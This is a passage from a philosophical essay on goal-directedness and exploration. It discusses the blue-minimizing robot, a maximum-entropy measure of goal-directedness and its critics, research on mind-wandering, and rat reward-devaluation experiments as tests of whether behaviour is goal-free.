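We can also test a proposed goal by changing the circumstances. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Someone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

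Alexander describes a robot that shoots at blue things and so seems to have the goal of minimising blue. If a grey projector produces a blue hologram, a robot with that goal should destroy the projector, but this one keeps firing through the hologram. If we fit its camera with a lens that swaps colours, the robot does nothing to stop us and starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander considers revising the description to say that the robot minimises whatever its visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. He compares this to overfitting, where a curve passes through every existing data point but fails to predict new ones. In his view the robot is only carrying out its program, not minimising anything, and the goal belonged to the people who built it.

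Some readers disagreed, and one argued that a goal is what a control system keeps constant, so explaining how the robot works doesn't show that it has no goal. A thermostat on a workbench just opens and closes a switch as its sensor warms and cools, but in a room it keeps the temperature steady. Alexander replied that the robot's program contains nothing corresponding to the number of blue objects.

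Both have a point, because they are considering different goals. The robot fires at the hologram, so its goal can't be to destroy blue objects. It could still have a goal in the weaker sense that a regulator does, which would be to keep blue out of its camera image. A robot with that goal would fire at the hologram, and at yellow things once it has the lens. But a more resourceful robot with the same goal could simply turn its camera to the wall, which the actual robot doesn't do. This robot corrects one kind of departure from its target in one way, so "goal" fits it only loosely.

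The word fits a bottle cap, another example from these debates, even less well. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, and we could say it aims to do this. But if someone loosens it, it does nothing to tighten itself again.

Shah's companion post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, treats this kind of test as the reason we talk about goals. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If we change the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second loses to almost anyone. We can predict the first by supposing it is trying to win. We could say the second is trying to do what its table prescribes. Shah doesn't think that should count as a goal, but he admits he has no theory of which goals should.

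### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a numerical version of the test. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's choices by supposing it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

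A goal doesn't yield a prediction by itself, because agents can pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore calculate the measure like this:

1. Choose a utility function to represent the goal.
2. For each average utility the agent could attain, find the most random policy that attains it. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does.
3. Out of these policies, take the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices.
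4. Subtract the score that a uniformly random guess would get.

In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is

MEG(π) = max E Σ [log π\*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where π\* is one of the policies from step 2, *d* is what the agent does, *s* is what it observes and *n* is the number of options it has. E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour, and the sum runs over its decisions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a single decision, π\* chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain.

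Suppose an agent has two actions, the goal favours the first, and the agent takes the first 90% of the time. The best prediction gives the first action a probability of 0.9, so its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. A random guess gives each action a probability of 0.5, so its average log probability is ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats.

| How often the agent takes the favoured action | Score (nats) |
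|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate the scores for 80% and 100% using the example of a mouse that moves toward or away from some cheese. The other scores follow from the same formula.

An agent that chooses uniformly at random scores 0 for every goal. If a goal led us to expect one action more than the other, we would predict the agent's choices less well than by guessing, so the best we can do is set β to 0 and guess. The coin-flipping agent maximises a constant utility function perfectly, but it still scores 0 because that function doesn't help us predict its actions.

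Oddly, an agent that avoids the favoured action 90% of the time also scores 0.37 on this measure, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the agent's results are to be accidental, and they note that anyone who dislikes it can add a minus sign.

### Which goals to allow

The twitching robot is a harder case. If we allow utility functions over the robot's own actions, Shah's construction works as before, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score. They avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as the robot's position. Their measure is always 0 for anything the agent can't affect, so the robot scores 0 if twitching makes no difference to what we measure.

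But suppose the robot could have rolled forward. Then a goal of staying where it is predicts the twitching perfectly, and the robot gets the highest possible score. We could test whether this is more than a coincidence by tilting the floor and seeing whether the robot climbs back after sliding down.

Another way to exclude contrived goals is to penalise complicated ones. MacDermott and colleagues mention work from 2018 by Laurent Orseau and others, who weight possible utility functions in advance and estimate the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". A penalty for complexity makes it harder to attribute a goal to an agent that follows a long list of arbitrary moves, because the matching utility function has to be as long as the list. It doesn't rule out a goal for the twitching robot, since "always twitch" is about as simple as a goal can be.

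The choice of goals matters especially for exploration. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where it had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes blew it off course. They took a good policy and made it choose its action at random on some share of its moves, from 10% to 90%, which is a common way of making artificial agents explore. The more often it acted at random, the closer its score fell to 0, both for the goal of reaching the corner and for the best-fitting goal that their neural network could find. In the example with two actions, an agent that flips a coin on one decision in five, and otherwise takes its favoured action, takes that action 90% of the time, and its score falls from 0.69 to 0.37.

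The result can be quite different for directed exploration. Suppose that at each corner the walker can turn into a street she has already seen or one she hasn't, and the new street is on the left as often as on the right. She takes the new street nine times out of ten. If we allow only the goals of going left and going right, she scores 0, the same as someone flipping a coin, because she goes each way half the time. If we also allow the goal of being somewhere new, she scores 0.37 per corner. To include that goal, we need a record of where she has been, like the archive in novelty search.

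MacDermott and colleagues also found that easy goals score low. When they enlarged the target area in the grid so that more policies could reach it, the best policy's score fell because success had become weaker evidence of trying. Finding something interesting is an easy goal in an attractive town. Almost any route would achieve it, so the walker's success is weak evidence that she had that goal.

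A low score therefore doesn't establish that an agent has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues say their measure shows what evidence a set of variables provides, and can miss a goal nobody thought to measure. Using it also requires knowing what would have happened under other policies. A record of the walker's route wouldn't be enough, because we would also have to know which streets she passed up.

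### Criticisms and later measures

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse runs about a grid that contains no cheese. All strategies for getting cheese are equally good, so we can't tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score possible in this grid, so every mouse is as goal-directed toward cheese as it could be.

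A result of 0 is the right answer if we read it as a lack of evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, and the remedy is to put cheese in the grid. The result seems to be a problem only if we read it as proof that the mouse doesn't want cheese.

Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. Similarly, a walker who keeps choosing unfamiliar streets may want novelty, or may be avoiding a shopkeeper she met earlier. Both goals explain her choices equally well until she has to choose between a familiar street without the shopkeeper and a new one where he is standing. An investigator can use new situations to distinguish any two goals that predict different choices, but must first think of both goals.

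Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a later measure, by MacDermott's co-author Tom Everitt and others, that separates willingness from ability. It uses controlled tasks to estimate an agent's capabilities, then compares the agent's behaviour with the best it could do given those capabilities. A guest who never finds the cathedral because he can't read a map could still get a high score. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tests on language models show that this kind of goal-directedness is distinct from performance and generalises across tasks. That study also compares the agent's behaviour with its internal beliefs. If the guest walks briskly to the wrong square because his map is out of date, his route looks poor when judged by the real map but excellent when judged by the one he has.

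*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical. It considers only a system's outward behaviour, holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. This would be a problem for sorting all behaviour into goal-directed and goal-free, but less of one for comparing particular goals. We may be free to describe the second hotel guest as an agent or as a complicated mechanism, but if the cathedral's entrance were moved to the other side, we could predict where he went next from "he wants to get in" but not from "he wants to take the steps he takes".

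## What behaviour without a goal would have to be like

Anyone who thinks exploring can be free of goals faces a dilemma that seems to show no one can act without a goal. If the walker has no goal of any kind, there is no description under which she wanted to do what she is doing, and her movements are no more an action than a sneeze is. If she has any goal, her behaviour isn't free of goals.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because it excludes only actions that are free of every goal, including the thin goal of doing what one is doing. It doesn't exclude a walk that lacks one goal but has another. People who contrast exploring with pursuing a goal probably don't mean that exploring lacks every goal. But then they have to say which goals they mean, and how anyone could tell that a person lacks them.

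Two existing criteria might help, though neither was meant for exploration. The first is whether an agent would correct her behaviour if something pushed it off course. The second is whether she would carry on if the result were no longer worth having.

### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt compares two spiders in *The Problem of Action* (1978). One moves its legs to walk along the ground. The other's legs move in the same pattern, but only because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Frankfurt thinks only the first spider is doing something, because it guides the movement of its legs. Irving and Thompson, in *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, quote his explanation that purposive behaviour is "subject to adjustments which compensate for the effects of forces" that would otherwise interfere with it. For example, the first spider can climb over or go round a twig that blocks its way.

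An agent can guide a movement without adjusting it. Frankfurt's example is a driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is happy with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, since he would step in if it began to swerve. Frankfurt also distinguishes guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent. When the light fades, for example, a mechanism in a person's body widens her pupils without her guidance.

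The spider presumably has no destination in mind, so guidance doesn't require a represented end and is close to the idea of a goal as regulator. To escape the dilemma, we would need an example of something people do on purpose but don't guide. This sounds impossible if guidance is what makes a movement an action. The best candidate is letting one's mind wander.

### The purposeful wanderer

Irving and Thompson describe a programmer on her way home by subway. She thinks about the chicken she is going to cook, then a line of code, then a joke she heard that day. Two of the three topics are things she wants to get done, which is common even when thoughts seem aimless.

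In one study that Irving and Thompson report, at least 25% of people's wandering thoughts were about a specific goal. In another, researchers told some participants that they would be quizzed on the names of the US states after a concentration task. About 70% of these participants' wandering thoughts were about geography, compared with under 10% in the control groups. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind*, a critical article on Irving's work, gives the 70% as a share of participants, not thoughts, but the effect is large either way.

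*Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams* (Klinger, 2013) describes an experiment in which people heard two 15-minute stories at once, one in each ear. At certain points, the experimenters had changed a few words in one story to suggest one of the listener's own goals, and the words in the other ear to suggest someone else's. Ten seconds after each of these passages, the tape paused and the listener reported her thoughts. On average, 3.73 passages per session about the listener's own goals affected her thoughts, compared with 1.95 about someone else's. The difference disappeared when people heard tapes made for someone else.

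Since the listeners were supposed to pay moderate attention to the stories, their thoughts may not all have been wandering. An experiment on seven sleeping people avoids this problem. Words played to them as they slept turned up in 34% of their dreams when the words concerned the sleeper's own goals, and in 11% when they didn't.

In *Mind-wandering is unguided attention*, Zachary Irving calls this the puzzle of the purposeful wanderer. Mind-wandering seems purposeless almost by definition, yet people's goals often determine where their minds go. He answers that a goal can cause a thought without guiding what happens next. The programmer thinks about code because she has code to write, but when her thoughts move on to the joke, nothing draws her back to the code.

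He proposes that someone's attention is guided if she would feel pulled back to her topic after a distraction. A mathematician working on a proof in a library feels frustrated when students shuffle their papers, and returns to the proof. When a teacher broods over a difficult pupil, her thoughts also keep returning to him, even though she would prefer to stop. So guided thinking need not be voluntary or help the thinker get anything she wants.

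*Mind-Wandering*, a review of the philosophical literature, explains the test by distinguishing two kinds of control. Proactive control makes relevant thoughts more likely, and regulatory control brings attention back when it strays. A wandering mind lacks regulatory control, so we can't tell from a list of someone's thoughts whether her mind was wandering. Irving points out that a person could drift through a series of thoughts or call up the same series deliberately, and that the two cases differ in what would have happened if something had interrupted her.

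We can apply the same test to the two hotel guests. If a parade blocks the lane the walker was about to take, she goes another way and forgets about the lane. If it blocks the way to the cathedral, the other guest looks for a detour. So nothing guides the walker toward a particular place, but she guides her behaviour at a more general level, since she would get away from the talkative shopkeeper to go on wandering.

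### Objections to the test

Irving thinks that the evidence about wandering thoughts is a problem for Davidson, who explains actions by the wants and beliefs that cause them. *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* replies that Davidson requires the causes to work in the right way. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that he loses his grip. His wish caused the man to fall, but the climber didn't drop him on purpose. Similarly, the programmer's wish to finish her code may have brought the code to mind even though she didn't set out to think about it. If this is right, a goal can influence behaviour without being the goal of that behaviour.

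The same article offers two counterexamples to Irving's test. In the first, someone on a treadmill watches a mildly interesting television programme. Almost anything else would have distracted her, and she wouldn't have felt pulled back to the programme. But at six o'clock on a Sunday morning the gym is empty and nothing else happens, so she watches for ten minutes without a break. Her attention is unguided, but her mind isn't wandering.

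One reply is that such cases are too rare to matter. Another is that whatever normally makes people return to a topic might still be active in her, even though she wouldn't return to this one. The article answers that there is nothing abnormal about an empty gym, and that the second reply replaces the test with a mechanism that Irving would have to describe in more detail. The objection seems right about mind-wandering, but it doesn't show that the woman has the goal of watching the programme to the end. Similarly, the walker might follow the river for an hour only because nothing tempts her away, and someone watching from a bridge could easily think she had meant to.

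In the second counterexample, a man reading a novel about food remembers a meal he once had, imagines giving a dinner party, and then dreams of life as a celebrity chef. He keeps feeling pulled back to the book but can't resist continuing the daydream. His mind is wandering even though he passes the test for guided attention. Irving can't reply that attention is guided only if the guidance succeeds, because he says a waiter can guide a stack of plates without always balancing it perfectly.

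It would be better to say what the man's attention is guided toward. He feels drawn back to the book, but he wouldn't feel drawn back from thinking about his television career to thinking about the dinner party. His thoughts are therefore unguided with respect to each topic they pass through. Irving's definition doesn't allow for this, since it requires that the thinker wouldn't feel pulled back to anything.

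The article suggests instead that a wandering mind is "voluntarily passive". The thinker could direct her attention but lets other forces direct it, as someone might let a friend carry her. This describes a woman on a raft who lets the current take her downstream, but not the walker, who chooses where to go at every corner.

### Wandering on purpose

People often say that they let their minds wander intentionally. Up to 40% of laboratory reports of mind-wandering describe it this way, according to *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind*. Murray and Krasich, in *Can the Mind Wander Intentionally?*, argue that this conflicts with the usual definition in psychology, on which a wandering mind has thoughts unrelated to the person's task. The main part of their argument is roughly this:

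1. A person's mind is wandering only if her thoughts are unrelated to her task.
2. If she intends to let her mind wander, then letting it wander is her task.
3. Thoughts that contribute to a task are related to it, and wandering thoughts contribute to letting one's mind wander.
4. So if she intends to let her mind wander, her thoughts are related to her task, and her mind isn't wandering.

Murray and Krasich also consider whether the wandering could be intentional as a means to something else or as an expected side effect. They reject the first because a thought unrelated to a task can't be necessary for it. They reject the second because they think a side effect is intentional only if the person could have intended it directly.

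Murray and Krasich's argument is very like the dilemma about goals, with "task" in place of "goal". They leave open whether to give up the definition or to deny that anyone's mind wanders intentionally. In one experiment they discuss, people doing an easy version of a dull task reported more intentional wandering than people doing a hard version, although the total amount of wandering was about the same. This suggests that people who report intentional wandering are reporting something real. But Murray and Krasich point out that it might not be mind wandering, and could instead be something such as focused daydreaming or switching to another task.

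The contradiction seems more likely to come from the definition, which makes a thought about chicken "related to the task" only because the thinker has decided not to control what she thinks about. Irving's definition avoids the contradiction, because someone can intend to let her thoughts drift without intending them to stay on any topic. Irving (2021), in *Drifting and Directed Minds*, calls this a limit case of action in which a person "actively cultivates passivity". Murray and Krasich suspect that people can do this only by letting their minds continue to wander once they already are, since nobody can start on command. The walker, by contrast, can set off whenever she likes.

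Intentional mind-wandering therefore offers a partial way out of the dilemma. The thinker has the goal of letting her mind wander, but no goal determines what she thinks about next.

Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, argues that mechanisms in the mind monitor, evaluate and regulate wandering thoughts, and that this explains how these thoughts help people get what they want. He sees mind-wandering as an actively guided way of learning that can explore alternative goals, though too much of it can unsettle long-term plans. Even if Junker is right about the mechanisms, we would still have to ask whether the thinker does the regulating or whether it just happens in her, like the widening of her pupils. The programmer could have all these mechanisms and feel no pull back to the chicken.

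Whoever is right about mind-wandering, a lack of guidance is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploration. A surveyor mapping an unknown valley is exploring, but his work is tightly guided, and he would go back if he found he had missed a stream. The programmer's thoughts are unguided, but they may never move beyond familiar topics.

### When the reward loses its value

The second criterion comes from research on animal learning. A rat may press a lever in order to get food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the pressing because past rewards have strengthened the connection between the two. As long as the rat likes the food, both explanations predict that it will press. To test between them, researchers make the rat dislike the food, then give it the lever again. The lever delivers nothing during this test, because receiving the unpleasant food could discourage the rat from pressing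 under either explanation.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments in which hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The rats got the two foods on different days in the first experiment, and alternately within the same session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Since every rat had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, the difference must have depended on which food pressing had produced.

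Researchers can get a similar result without making the animals dislike anything. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for two different rewards, then had as much as they wanted of one reward. For the next five minutes neither lever delivered anything, and the rats pressed less on the lever that had delivered that reward (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001). F compares the difference between conditions with the variation that chance would produce, and is around 1 when there is no real difference.

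But Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training can make lever-pressing "autonomous", or independent of the current value of the food. He thought the amount of training mattered less than the steady rate at which a well-trained rat presses, because the rat no longer experiences getting more food when it presses more and less when it presses less. Lever-pressing can therefore be an action in one rat and a habit in another.

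*Stimulus control of habits* reports a clear case. The researchers trained rats to press one of two levers depending on a signal. They then gave some rats lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and these rats came to eat far fewer sucrose pellets than rats given a salt solution (F(1,18) = 36.84, p < 0.001). But in a test without pellets, the aversion had no detectable effect on how much the rats pressed (p > 0.40). The rats with the aversion pressed less only when the levers delivered pellets again (F(1,18) = 19.31).

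According to *Actions and Habits* (2018), goal-directed action depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. The rats' pressing in the test without pellets doesn't seem to have depended on such a desire, because it stayed the same when they no longer wanted the pellets. The pellets explain how the rats acquired the habit, but the rats weren't pressing to get them. Similarly, a man who leaves for the shops on his day off may find himself driving to his office. His job explains why he knows the route, but he isn't trying to get to work.

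### Two complications

A rat might also keep pressing because it hasn't yet found out that it no longer likes the food. Butterfill describes tests in which a rat becomes ill after drinking sugar solution and then presses the lever as eagerly as ever. Once the rat encounters the solution again, it avoids the solution and stops pressing. Butterfill concludes that the rat had been pressing because it still wanted the solution, so its behaviour was purposive even though it continued after the reward had lost its value.

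Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) tested this more closely in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to get a drink by performing two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After one session in which the drink was sugar solution, eight rats immediately got an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight got it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar.

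The next day, with nothing to drink, the first group performed the second action less than the other rats did (F(1,14) = 11.9), but performed the first action about as often (F < 1). In a further experiment, rats performed the first action less if they had tasted the sugar solution again after being ill. So the first part of this short routine, unlike the second, depended on whether the rats had had a chance to learn that they disliked the sugar. Balleine and colleagues mention experiments by Robert Rescorla in which rats needed no such chance, but suggest that his rats' actions came closer to the reward, like the second action here.

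A single piece of behaviour can also be partly a habit. A set of lecture slides, *minor action puzzle*, quotes Dickinson recalling that some pressing continued even after his rats had gone off the food, and that he suspected this part was habitual. *Actions and Habits* similarly holds that two systems run in parallel and add up to produce what the animal does. We may therefore not be able to say whether a single press was for the food.

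The criterion can help test whether someone is exploring to get a particular result. Suppose a visitor says she is trying new streets to find somewhere for lunch. If we give her a large lunch and she carries on just as before, she probably had another reason.

But the criterion doesn't single out exploring either. Habits are the clearest examples of behaviour that fails it, and a habit, which repeats something familiar, is nearly the opposite of exploration. The test also works only if the agent already connects the action with an outcome. Butterfill notes that an untrained rat presses the lever now and then, "as if out of curiosity", before it has discovered the sugar. We would learn nothing about these presses by making the rat averse to sugar beforehand. It can't be pressing to get sugar, because it doesn't know that the lever delivers any, but the presses aren't habits either.

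### What a claim about goal-free behaviour has to include

These difficulties suggest that a coherent claim about goal-free behaviour must first name the goal, or class of goals, that the behaviour is free of, and say at what level and over what period. Some philosophers define mind-wandering as a series of thoughts with no common goal, and compare it to wandering round a city, browsing in a bookshop and then buying a pastry. *Mind-Wandering* objects that whether thoughts fit this definition depends on how long a period we consider. Someone who works on a paper, answers an email and reads the sports headlines may have one goal over two minutes and three over ten. There is then no simple answer to whether her mind is wandering, but the claim that she had no single goal for the whole ten minutes is still true, because it specifies the period.

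There also has to be an observable difference between having the goal and lacking it. We can look for one by changing the circumstances, as with the robot that shot at blue things. If the agent carries on as before, this is evidence that she lacked the goal only if she knew about the change. The rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again didn't know about it, so carrying on as before wouldn't show that they lacked the goal.

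A third requirement is to distinguish having no goal from having a vague one, since even the hope of finding something interesting can be a real goal. Klinger counts finding out more about a possible job or relationship as a goal, so on his definition a person can pursue a goal by exploring what goals she might have. Anyone who says she has no goal must mean that she has no specific goal.

We also have to separate the agent's goals from the function that evolution or a designer gave her behaviour. Klinger argues that people's minds wander so much of the time that natural selection must have favoured it, and that every human adaptation evolved, directly or indirectly, to help people pursue goals. Some biologists would object that a trait can spread as a by-product of another. But even if Klinger is right, he has explained why people's minds wander, not what the programmer wanted on the subway.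 Irving likewise says that calling mind-wandering purposeless doesn't mean it has no function. Babbling may exist because it helps babies learn to talk, but learning to talk isn't the baby's goal.

Finally, behaviour has to be more than noise to count as exploration. Suppose a woman on a long, straight street tosses a coin at each corner to decide whether to go forward or back. After a hundred moves she will have seen only about 16 different corners on average, whereas she would have seen 101 by walking straight on, because each toss is as likely to return her to the corner she just left as to take her on to the next. When people explore, what they do next usually depends on what they have already seen.

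This last requirement makes the others harder to meet. If the walker avoids streets she has already seen, then unfamiliarity regulates her behaviour and may well be something she wants. So exploration that is more than noise probably has some goal, though it can be free of many others.

The table applies the requirements to five cases. The walker here is the woman who left her hotel with no destination and wasn't hoping to find anything in particular.

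| Case | Free of what, and for how long | How we could tell | What goal or function remains | Is it exploring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walker | Any destination or planned result, for the whole afternoon | If a street is closed she looks for no detour, and she turns down a lift | Wandering; brief goals such as crossing a bridge | Yes, because she favours streets she hasn't seen |
| A wandering mind | Staying on any one topic, while the wandering lasts | After an interruption, she feels no pull back to the topic | Perhaps the intention to let her mind wander; perhaps a function in planning | Only when it turns up something new |
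| A rat's habit | Getting the food, during the test | It presses as much as before, although it has tasted the food and disliked it | Perhaps hitting the lever; past rewards explain the habit | No |
| A coin-flipper | Going one way rather than the other, at each toss | Making one side more attractive changes nothing | For a person, doing what the coin dictates | No, though it may find new things by chance |
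| Novelty search | Reaching the end of the maze, whenever it selects parents | Moving the end of the maze doesn't change which parents it selects | A high novelty score; the designers' wish to solve the maze | Yes, but only the population as a whole |

The coin-flipper meets the first two requirements most easily, which is why it scored zero on the measure of goal-directedness for every goal. But it is also the least like an explorer. Novelty search explores well but has a precise rule for what it favours. The claim that it ignores the maze's exit is still easy to check, because moving the exit would change which parents the algorithm selects only in the version that rewards closeness to the exit.

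The entry for the walker doesn't show whether seeing new things is one of her goals. We could find out by waiting until she had lost her taste for them, perhaps after a month of unfamiliar towns. If she then went back to her favourite square, seeing new things had probably been one of her goals. But if she were a seasoned traveller, she might keep taking unfamiliar turnings out of habit, even though she knew that new places no longer gave her any pleasure. Novelty would still regulate her choices, and her route wouldn't be merely random because it would depend on what she had already seen. But wanting to see something new wouldn't be her reason for exploring.
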